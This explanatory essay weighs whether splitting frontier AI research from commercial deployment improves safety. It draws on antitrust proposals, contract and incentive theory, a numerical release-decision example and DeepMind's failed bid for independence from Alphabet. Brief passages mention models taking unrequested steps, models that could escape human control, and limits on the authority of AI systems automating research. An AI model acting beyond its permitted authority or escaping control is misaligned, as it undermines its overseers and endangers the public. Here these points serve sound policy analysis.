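# Does separating frontier AI research from commercial deployment into different organizations improve safety?

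## What would it mean to separate frontier research from commercial deployment?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and the best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also sell products made with them. Under separation, one organization would train the models and another would turn them into products and sell them. Supporters expect a laboratory with nothing to sell to be more willing to hold back a dangerous model. Sceptics answer that the laboratory would still need funding and would know less about how people use its models.

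Structural separation, the stronger form, places research and deployment in organizations with different owners and managers, by law or by choice. Functional separation, the weaker form, keeps both in one organization but puts them under separate management, budgets or rules.

The leading developers are not close to either form of separation. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe how closely selling models and making applications are now combined. Anthropic sells access to its model Claude and also markets its own programming tool, Claude Code. Google has put its Gemini models into search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. OpenAI has been buying application companies in coding, personal finance and health. Application developers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in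 2025, three times as much as the year before.

### One model, from training to use

Suppose a company is building a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It needs a great many specialised chips, which it owns or rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Training on those chips produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

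Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Some tests measure the model's skill, and others check for dangerous behavior, such as helping a stranger break into a hospital's network or taking steps that nobody asked for. Bad results can lead to more training.

The company's own staff may well start using the model before any customer does, having it write code and run experiments for its successor. This is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the evaluation organization Apollo Research, treats it as a key source of benefits and risks because the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Apollo also found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. In this broad sense, deployment means any use of a model, whether by customers or staff.

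Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, when, and with what safeguards. The company might first give access to a few trusted security firms, block certain kinds of request, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. It can sell a finished product, or sell access that lets other companies' programs send requests to the model and get answers back. After release, staff look for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and, if the problems are serious enough, withdraw the model. The people who train the next model receive both the revenue and the lessons from this one.

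This sequence could be divided between organizations at several points. One organization could handle the chips and another the model, or one could build the model and another test it. Another option is to change only who decides on release, giving that decision to an outsider. The division that best fits the words "research" and "deployment" comes later, between the model and the products that companies sell with it.

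Research and deployment are hard to separate cleanly. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, while others, such as filters and identity checks, are part of the product. A laboratory that hands its model weights to a product company gives up control over the filters and checks. If it keeps the weights and runs the model for the product company, it is still doing much of the deployment. Separating the two organizations also doesn't restrict how the laboratory deploys its models internally.

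*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) describes how the US communications regulator faced this difficulty when it tried to keep telephone carriers separate from the young data-processing business. The regulator came to see its first distinction, between carriers and data processors, as unworkable, and rebuilt the rule around basic and enhanced services. A law that separated "models" from "applications" would probably need similar revision, because a simple chatbot is little more than a model with a text box.

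### What a separation can cut

At least five ties connect a laboratory to the seller of its models: ownership, money, staff, information and the right to decide on release. A separation can cut some of these ties and leave the rest, and which ones it cuts matters more than what the arrangement is called.

Ownership determines who appoints the directors and who gains when the shares rise. Khan found two kinds of ban in past laws. Complete bans forbade a company any involvement or interest in the other activity, while partial bans let it conduct that activity through a separate affiliate. She saw no clear pattern in which kind lawmakers chose.

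A laboratory may share no shareholders with a product company and still depend on its payments. In frontier AI, much of the question is how computing capacity is divided. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer in which capability research (the work of making stronger models), safety research and customers all compete for the same capacity. Its reference allocation is 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. According to the paper, Anthropic describes its own capacity as "a single, fungible pool". A split would divide that pool. The research side would no longer give up chips to customers, but it would also lose the revenue that helped to pay for them, and the split alone would not direct the freed capacity towards safety research.

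Separate payrolls, likewise, do little if researchers hold shares in the product company or expect their next job there.

The laboratory and the seller can exchange useful information, since the laboratory knows how it trained the model and where testing went badly, and the seller knows what customers try to do with it. Cutting off this exchange can guard against capability leakage, in which dangerous abilities, or the knowledge of how to build them, reach people outside the developer's control. It does less against distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs and so copies some of its abilities, because the seller still provides those outputs to customers. It can also keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them.

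The right to decide on release can be assigned independently of company structure. A statute could give a regulator a veto over releases and leave every company intact. Or research and deployment could be split into two companies whose contract still lets the one selling the products choose what to release and when. The terms of that contract would depend on each side's bargaining power, which depends on what it could do without an agreement. A laboratory with only one paying customer would therefore be in a weak position to refuse that customer's terms.

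Six forms of separation exist or have been proposed, and three need defining. A spin-off is a part of a company that has become its own company. A licensing laboratory develops models and charges other companies for the right to sell them. An independent safety laboratory is an organization outside the developers that studies or tests AI systems for danger. The table shows which ties each form usually cuts, though a contract or statute could change any entry.

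| Form | Ownership | Money | Staff | Information | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate division | No | Partly: own budget, set from above | Partly: own managers | Only where internal rules block it | No: top management decides |
| Subsidiary | No: parent holds the shares | Partly: own accounts, parent's funds | Mostly: own employees | Partly | Partly: own board, which the parent appoints |
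| Spin-off | Yes, unless the parent keeps a stake | Partly: supply contracts may remain | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unless a contract gives it back |
| Licensing laboratory | Yes, unless the licensee buys a stake | No: sales pay for research | Yes | Partly: the licence sets what passes | Shared with the licensee |
| Public or international laboratory | Yes | Yes, if taxpayers fund it | Yes | Depends on its secrecy rules | Yes: governments decide |
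| Independent safety laboratory | Yes, for safety work only | Only if developers do not pay | Yes | No: testers need access | No, unless a law grants a veto |

A separate division or subsidiary is still controlled by the company's leaders, which is one reason DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought, spent years seeking more independence. A spin-off is a fuller separation, but companies often use them for financial reasons. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* records that General Electric spun off its transportation and healthcare businesses, and that specialist firms attract higher valuations than rivals inside diversified groups. Spinning off an AI laboratory would therefore be weak evidence of concern for safety.

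OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is a well-known example of licensing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Microsoft had mature rules for deployment, while frontier capability work, safety research and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those organizations therefore understood the technology better than Microsoft, which was selling it.

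Unlike the other forms of separation, an independent safety laboratory fails if developers stop sharing information with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so that nobody has to rely on companies "grading their own homework". Some outside testers become embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

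### What would count as safer

"Safer" is too loose a word to test a reorganization against. It covers at least five outcomes, and they can move in opposite directions.

A release counts as harmful if a careful person, looking at the same test results, would have held the model back or shipped it with stronger safeguards. Accidents and misuse happen after release, such as when a model deletes a company's records or a criminal uses it to write an attack. Even a sound release can end in harm if nobody monitors the model afterward. Separation could therefore improve release decisions but increase the number of accidents if it weakened monitoring.

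The danger from unreleased models is easy to overlook. Thieves can steal their weights, and insiders can misuse them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also gives reasons why companies may cut back external deployment for competitive gain while applying their best systems to high-value work such as automating AI research. Danger would then increase even as companies released fewer models.

Slower racing means that developers take fewer shortcuts out of fear that a rival will get there first. Without customers, developers have one less reason to hurry, but scientific prestige and governments' wish to stay ahead remain. Finally, safety research has to grow and improve. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models this research as a growing stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard, so the earlier the knowledge arrives, the more hazards it reduces. The quality of the research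 depends partly on access to current models, because findings about last year's models may not hold for this year's.

A fair comparison should also hold the law constant and change only the organizational structure. An independent laboratory under strict law will look safer than an integrated company under none, but the difference may be due to the law.

### Who wants separation, and for what reason

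Most proposals to break up AI companies or restrain them in similar ways are not mainly about safety. Several come from antitrust law, which protects competition.

Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, calls for full separation, though for online platforms rather than AI. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace and competes in it with merchants who depend on it. She wants lawmakers to reconsider rules that would stop a dominant platform from doing both. She draws six reasons for such rules from the history of railways, banks and telephones: ending conflicts of interest, stopping companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, keeping systems resilient, promoting diversity, preventing excessive concentrations of power, and making the rules easy to administer.

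Part of that history applies to AI safety. When the US government settled its case against the telephone monopoly AT&T, the Justice Department argued that forbidding discrimination against rivals would not be enough, and that the remedy had to address the incentive to discriminate. Someone worried about rushed AI releases could similarly argue for removing the reason to rush instead of policing release decisions. The analogy is limited because a laboratory that licenses its models for a share of sales still earns more when they ship, whereas the local telephone companies created by the break-up no longer had a sister company in long-distance calls to favour. The AT&T settlement also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access, and Khan notes that most past separations came with a similar rule.

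In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi apply the concern about integrated companies to AI. They describe a competitive market as one where every layer of the supply chain, from chips and data through models to applications, has several competing companies, and no company works on more than one layer.

Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a non-discrimination rule rather than separation. They write that model companies building applications "is not the problem"; they object to a company using its control of the model against customers who compete with it. In mid-2025, for example, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. The rule would forbid this, as well as giving rivals worse prices, speed or quality and using customers' data to copy their products. It is meant to protect competition and would not affect the decision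 to release a model. It could even reduce safety if a developer had to defend every refusal to serve a customer, although it bans only "unjust" discrimination and a legislature could exempt refusals on safety grounds.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, combines the two motives. In October 2026 she published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. It would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal confirmed that Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between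 AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). In her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that the charter would break Big Tech's grip on AI and ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction.

Jayapal's framework mainly separates infrastructure from models, so one company could still train a frontier model and, with approval, sell it. Chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how the rules would apply to particular companies. Most of the safety benefit would probably come from the approval rule and the government testing that supports it, and Congress could enact both without breaking up any company.

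*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) defends the present partnerships between large platforms and independent AI developers. The platforms supply capital and computing, the developers supply innovation, and Barnett considers this most likely an efficient division of labour. Developers typically work with several platforms at once, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out rivals. No firm is the only source of any component, and investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent model developers by August 2025. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust action now, and likens regulators who intervene before any harm has appeared to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*.

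Barnett's argument is about prices, entry and innovation, so it neither supports nor refutes a safety case for separation. It is also a limited defence of integrated companies, because its main example, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, already places frontier research and part of the selling in different firms. Barnett defends their freedom to connect through investment and contracts. Anyone who wanted to end the investment as well would have to find the capital elsewhere.

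A 2025 plan for OpenAI comes closest in form to a split between research and products. OpenAI was then preparing to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit against a public purpose stated in its charter. The newsletter essay *Breaking Up OpenAI* instead proposed a nonprofit "AGI Trust" for research and a product company free to use anyone's models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The trust's funding would come from donations, public grants, licence deals and a 10 to 25 percent stake in the product company; at the valuation of the time, that stake was worth $30 billion to $75 billion. The product company could get early or priority access to new models for a limited period.

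The essay justifies the split by OpenAI's founding mission and by the profits a product company could make without research costs. It doesn't cite safety as a reason, and parts of the plan would worry a safety advocate. The trust would own part of the company that gains from early releases, so research would still be financially tied to commercial deployment. Its shares would also provide no money for chips until they were sold or paid a dividend, and the essay cites expected losses of up to $44 billion between 2023 and 2028. Above all, the trust would release its models as open source, and nobody can recall model weights or monitor their use once they are public.

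The plans that start from safety go much further. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, warned in the *Financial Times* that a few companies were racing to build "God-like AI" without oversight and without knowing how to do it safely. He proposed an "Island", which *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI* (2023) describes as a place where developers could experiment with AGI under controlled and supervised conditions. Developers could release systems from the Island for commercial use only after proving them safe. Of all these plans, it most directly separates research from commerce for the sake of safety.

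*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes an institution to carry out a similar idea. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility, and development of advanced models everywhere else would stop. It would be highly secure and work on systems that are safe by design, with international support and benefits for all member countries. The aim, according to *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, is to take AGI development "out of the hands of private firms". This safety proposal conflicts with the antitrust one, since MAGIC would permit only one developer and Stucke and Ezrachi's ideal market has many rivals in every layer.

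Other plans borrow the name of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that many governments fund together, but a "CERN for AI" can mean different things. Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes a version designed for safety, which would merge frontier efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports a related hope from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating "in a scientific way" as AGI came close.

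The European version has at least as much to do with catching up. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank CFG, argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. The project's aims include trustworthy AI as well as competitiveness. Under the plan in CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, member countries keep ultimate control and two expert boards advise them, one on the project's mission and the other on "Scaling & Deployment". Since one board covers deployment, the models are presumably meant to reach users, so the plan would change who owns frontier research more than it would separate research from use.

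Moving research out of private companies does not make it safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a centralized project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo. The paper sets out seven safety features, informed by interviews with experts. One is a plan for automated research, with board-approved limits on the authority of the AI systems that carry it out. A laboratory with no customers would need those limits as much as a company does, because the danger they address arises during research, before there is a product to sell.

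## What does economic theory predict?

Economists have long studied when two kinds of work belong in one company. Most of them had teachers, printers or salespeople in mind, so how well their predictions apply to AI developers depends largely on whether the same assumptions hold.

### Rewards and measurement

If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem. A worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer has a noisy measure of only some of them. Pay consists of a salary plus a bonus that rises with the measure. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is

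a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which extra effort on each task gets harder for the worker, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ².

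When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, so the numerator falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, and the bonus should shrink with it. The bonus can shrink to zero even if the other task is measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat salary is best when the work is worthless without some unmeasured effort and the worker can switch freely between tasks.

A frontier developer can count revenue, users, benchmark scores and launch dates, but it can't count the accidents that careful work prevented. Large rewards for measurable results would therefore draw employees away from safety work. The company could weaken those rewards for everyone, or it could assign safety work and easily measured work to different people. In the model, an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the tasks that are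 easiest to monitor, and reward the second more strongly for results.

That result is about jobs under one employer. In *Agency Costs and Innovation*, Holmström (1988) extends the idea to companies and argues that motivating both innovation and routine work costs more inside one organization than in two. Large companies are organized for production and marketing, and the rules that keep those activities orderly discourage experimentation.

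Holmström's theory gives more support to separating safety work from both capability research and deployment than to separating research from deployment. The hard-to-measure work he discusses is innovation, whereas the concern here is safety. Capability research has its own benchmarks and deadlines, and separating research from deployment would still leave safety staff in the same laboratory as capability researchers.

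Holmstrom and Milgrom's comparison of employees with independent contractors points towards integration. Contractors work under strong incentives and employees under weak ones, and employment does better when performance is hard to measure. They cite a study which found that electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A laboratory that depends on licence fees looks more like the franchisee. It would have its own reputation to protect, but it could also feel commercial pressure more sharply than a salaried research division.

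The model also assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done. If most of the damage from an accident would fall on outsiders, the owners may want too little safety work, and rearranging jobs would not change that. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that employers cannot always separate quality from output. Safeguards trained into an AI model are a likely example.

### Decisions that the contract leaves open

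Even a long licence between a laboratory and a product company might have no clause for an ability that a model unexpectedly shows in testing. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) treat ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover. If a publisher's contract with a printer has no clause about a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. Similarly, if a licence has no clause about delaying a risky model, the owner of the weights decides whether to delay it. A cloud provider also decides how its chips are used where the rental contract does not cover the matter.

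In their model, two managers sign a contract and then invest effort that no court could verify. Later, when circumstances are clear, they bargain over what to do. Both know the same facts and bargaining costs nothing, so they always choose what is best for them jointly, regardless of who owns what. Ownership affects how they divide the gains, and so how much effort each puts in beforehand. One company should buy the other if gaining control improves its own manager's work by more than losing control harms the other manager's work.

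Separate ownership has one clear advantage over a subsidiary. A parent company may promise its laboratory freedom over releases, but Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot commit to intervening only selectively, because nobody can specify the relevant powers in advance. However, the model includes only the two companies' gains. The people an accident would hurt take no part in the bargaining, so a deal that is efficient in the model can still be dangerous.

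*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applied the approach to research. Nobody can fully describe an innovation before it exists, so a contract can specify little beyond who will own it. *The ownership and financing of innovation in R&D races* (Fulghieri and Sevilir, 2001) reports Aghion and Tirole's conclusion that ownership should go to whichever side is more productive, the research unit or its customer. A shortage of money can prevent this.

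For example, suppose a model would be worth $8 billion if the laboratory owned it but only $5 billion if the customer did, because the laboratory would work harder on a model it owned. If the laboratory owns the model, the two sides bargain and take $4 billion each. If the customer owns it, the customer keeps all $5 billion. Laboratory ownership creates $3 billion more value, but the customer would lose $1 billion by agreeing to it and wants that sum in advance. If the laboratory doesn't have $1 billion, the customer keeps ownership.

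Outside investors can relieve the research unit's cash shortage, although Fulghieri and Sevilir note that selling them shares weakens the unit's own incentive to work. The shortage may also matter less when the research unit and its customers talk to each other. *The Management of Innovation* (2017), a laboratory experiment with 576 participants, found that ownership affected investment and the division of revenue as the theory predicts, but that communication could make customers more willing to give ownership to a research unit short of cash. In biotechnology, *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) found that research firms with more money kept more control.

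The assumption that both sides know the same facts is doubtful for AI, since the laboratory usually knows its model better than the customer does. *Organizational Design of R&D Activities* compares independent and in-house research when only the research unit knows the true cost of development. In its model, integration does better if the products that cost most to develop also tend to earn least. This condition is narrow, but the result shows that unequal knowledge can favour integration.

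Public ownership changes the incentives again. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes a 1997 model by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny of services such as prisons, where a manager can invest in improving quality or in cutting costs at the expense of quality. A private contractor has strong incentives to do both and typically cuts costs too far, while a government-employed manager has little incentive to do either. By analogy, a public AI laboratory would be less tempted to skimp on testing, but also less eager to invent better tests.

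### Responsibility for harm

An accident with a licensed model may happen both because the laboratory trained the model badly and because the product company failed to notice how customers were using it. Suppose a monitoring system costs $60 million and cuts expected losses from accidents by $100 million. An integrated company that bears all those losses would buy it. If two separate companies each bear half the losses, neither would buy it alone, because it would pay $60 million to save $50 million. They could share the cost, but each has some reason to wait in the hope that the other pays.

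Holmström found a similar weakness in teams, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. When team members divide everything they earn, each works too little because part of the benefit goes to colleagues. An outside owner can help because the members' pay no longer has to add up to the team's income. The equivalent for accidents would be a law that let total penalties exceed the damage, so that each company faced a penalty equal to the full damage.

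Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that two workers should never be jointly responsible for a task, though for a different reason. Rewarding both for the same task exposes both to the luck involved in measuring it, when only one needs to bear that risk. If this carries over to companies, a contract should make one company responsible for each safeguard. For example, the laboratory could be responsible for testing before release and the product company for closing abusive accounts. The argument from divided responsibility is therefore strongest against a split that leaves unclear who holds each duty.

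Clearly assigned duties do not help if the responsible company is too small to pay for the damage. A laboratory with $5 billion in assets can lose no more from a $50 billion accident than from a $5 billion one. An integrated technology group has more to lose, and for very large accidents this difference may be the more serious drawback of a split.

### Rivals

A developer's caution also depends on its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are trying to build the first transformative AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can greater enmity between them. The danger can also grow when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration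 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the result about enmity in arguing for cooperation.

In the model, being first is worth a great deal and the teams have no products. Splitting three integrated companies into three laboratories and three product companies would leave three laboratories in the race.

Separation might attract more companies to frontier AI research. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, observe that a company must spend heavily on deployment, marketing and distribution to keep a first-mover advantage. A new laboratory that could license its model to an established seller would avoid much of that spending. The high cost of training would still keep most newcomers out, and Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the best models to tend towards monopoly. They think concentration may help safety in one respect,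 since competition can push companies to deploy sooner and spend less on safety research.

Separation could also spread knowledge between rivals. A product company that buys from three laboratories may see all three models before release, and it would have reason to tell each laboratory that it was falling behind. The laboratories would still compete for customers, so Felstead's concern that antitrust law deters rivals from sharing safety information or agreeing to pause would remain.

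Fulghieri and Sevilir model a race between two pairs, each made up of a research unit and the company that will develop its discovery. Each pair chooses whether to merge into one firm, sees the other pair's choice, and then decides how hard to work. Merging can commit a pair to moving faster, and pairs are more likely to merge as competition grows. Integration can thus be an effect of racing, and a law that kept the research unit and company separate in both pairs might slow them down.

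The same paper, a preliminary draft, finds that if the research unit is productive enough and competition is intense enough, the larger company does best to give the unit ownership of the discovery and pay for the work through an alliance. Ownership strengthens the unit's incentive to work, so an independent laboratory with a rich partner may be the faster competitor, which should worry supporters of separation. The model covers only speed, not accidents, so it cannot show how much either arrangement would reduce safety.

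### A release decision in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. A model is ready for release, and its developer could spend another week testing it. The delay would cost $400 million in revenue and cut the chance of a serious accident by 0.5 percentage points. If the accident happened, whoever made the release decision would bear $20 billion of the loss. A decider who looks only at its own finances waits if

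share of revenue × $400 million + payments lost by waiting < 0.005 × loss borne

The right-hand side comes to $100 million, so a developer waits if waiting would lose it less than that. An integrated firm would lose the full $400 million, so it releases. A laboratory that earns 20 percent of the revenue would lose $80 million, so it waits. The laboratory would release if its share were above 25 percent.

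| Who decides, and on what terms | Cost of waiting | Expected saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated firm | $400 million | $100 million | Release |
| Laboratory with 20% of revenue | $80 million | $100 million | Wait |
| Product company with 80% of revenue | $320 million | $100 million | Release |
| Laboratory with 20% and a $50 million milestone payment | $130 million | $100 million | Release |
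| Laboratory with 20%, bearing half the loss | $80 million | $50 million | Release |
| Product company with 80%, bearing half the loss | $320 million | $50 million | Release |

Giving the decision to the product company restores nearly all the pressure that the integrated firm faced. The milestone payment in the table is a bonus that the laboratory receives only if the model ships on time, and any bonus above $20 million would lead it to ship rather than wait. Halving the harm that each side bears has the same effect without a bonus, because with $10 billion at stake the laboratory would wait only if its share of revenue were below 12.5 percent.

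The laboratory waits in only one case, and even then the product company could pay it to release at once. Waiting leaves the laboratory $20 million better off and costs the product company $320 million. If the product company bears none of the accident loss, both would gain from a $100 million payment to the laboratory for immediate release. Grossman and Hart assume this kind of costless bargaining, which leads two separate companies to the same decision as one integrated firm. The companies could also make the deal in advance by agreeing on a milestone payment. Separation changes the outcome only if something stops the laboratory from accepting payment to release, such as a law, a binding charter or directors who refuse.

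Waiting may also be the wrong choice. If a week's delay costs society $400 million, the integrated firm would be right to release if total damage were $20 billion and wrong if it exceeded $80 billion. At $100 billion, a week's testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, and an integrated firm that had to pay for all the damage would wait without any change in its structure.

### When theory favours separation

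Separation looks most promising when the laboratory owns the weights, controls the release decision and gains little from an early launch. The law must also prevent the laboratory from selling that decision and hold it liable for most of the harm it could prevent. Each safeguard needs one company clearly responsible for it, and the split should not increase the number of competing laboratories.

Economic theory does not support a split, and may favour integration, when the laboratory depends on a single customer, is paid for speed or has too few assets to pay for a large accident. It also does not support a split when safety depends on close work between the people who train a model and those who monitor its use. If lawmakers can make an integrated company bear the full cost of accidents, or give a regulator the release decision, they may get extra testing without a split.

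Some of the favourable conditions conflict. A laboratory that receives only 20 percent of revenue has less reason to rush, but it also has less money for chips, and a shortage of money may force it to give up ownership and, with it, control over release. A larger share would ease the shortage but give the laboratory more reason to rush. Funding that does not depend on sales, such as taxpayer money or an endowment, would avoid this conflict, provided its funders did not have their own reasons to want speed.

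## Can a research laboratory become independent of the companies that fund it?

DeepMind spent years asking its owner for independence. OpenAI wrote independence into its legal structure, and two newer laboratories, Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, began as separate companies. All four have relied on a large technology company for computing power. How independent they could be has depended largely on who controlled the chips, cash, employees' shares, code, patents and model weights. It has also depended on what each side could do if talks broke down.

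### DeepMind asks to leave Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The founders did not think a single company should control very powerful AI, and they tried to stay somewhat independent of Google. A chance to do so came in 2015, when Google became a subsidiary of a new holding company, Alphabet, whose other businesses had their own chief executives.

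Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind describes the laboratory's talks with Alphabet, which ran from 2015 to 2019. One proposal would have given DeepMind a board with three members from the laboratory, three from Alphabet and three independents, who would have had the deciding votes when the laboratory and Alphabet disagreed. Alphabet could have lost a vote on whether to sell DeepMind's models to an army, for example, but DeepMind would still have needed Alphabet's money and chips.

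DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, which would have let them turn down a bad offer from Google. In 2017 and 2018 the two sides discussed something close to separating research from deployment. DeepMind's applied work would have moved into Google, and its research side would have become a separate company, tied to Google by a technology licence and $15 billion in funding over ten years. At that rate of $1.5 billion a year, the $5 billion from outside investors would have paid for just over three years of research.

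This plan partly fits what economic theory recommends, since a laboratory with ten years of agreed payments has little financial reason to rush out a model. But Google would have been both the main funder and the main customer. Even a binding contract would have ended after ten years, and a laboratory that expected to need Google's money again would have had reason to keep Google happy long before then.

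The $15 billion might have run out before the eleventh year, because nobody in 2018 knew how expensive frontier research would become. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's costs were therefore about $34.5 billion, and at that rate $15 billion would have lasted about four months. A laboratory with no customers would not have had to pay to serve them, but it would probably still have had to ask Google for more money.

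The talks failed, which became public in 2021 through articles such as *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Alphabet's stronger bargaining position explains much of the result. It owned DeepMind's shares, and with them its intellectual property, so DeepMind could not separate without Alphabet's consent. Alphabet also covered DeepMind's costs, ran the data centers and paid researchers partly in Alphabet stock. It would keep everything it already had if the talks failed.

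Hassabis and his colleagues could have resigned and started again with outside money, but they would have left behind their code, their chips and any researchers who preferred to keep their Alphabet shares. The possibility that they would leave still gave them some leverage, because few people could do the work, and this may be why Alphabet kept negotiating for four years. Over the same years AI was becoming more important to Google's products, which gave Alphabet more to lose by agreeing to their independence.

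Hassabis stayed at Google, which in 2023 merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of both. His decision to take that job suggests he had come to value influence inside Google more than formal independence from it.

### What an independent board can do inside a parent company

The board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's offers some idea of how DeepMind's nine-member board might have worked. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, describes its history. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. Those directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

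For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the licence of the company's Israeli licensee would not be renewed. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent rights it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

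Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new owner then introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

The directors had enough power to cost Unilever a great deal, but they didn't control the factories or the money, and Unilever found a way around them. DeepMind's independent directors would have been in a similar position if they had blocked a product that Google badly wanted. Google could have cut the laboratory's computing budget or built the product with its own engineers. But the directors might also have gone twenty years before such a conflict, and frontier AI may not need independent oversight for much longer than that.

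### DeepMind after August 2026

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president rather than chief executive, reporting to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. In a message to staff published in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. The 2017–2018 plan would have put research and products in separate companies.

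*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. They thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

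Both accounts could be partly right. Researchers may remain free to choose their topics while Google decides how many chips they get and when their models are released. The new reporting line removes one person between the laboratory and Google's chief executive on those decisions. The change came after Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". This puts pressure on the laboratory to release models sooner, although neither account includes evidence that Google cut back its safety testing.

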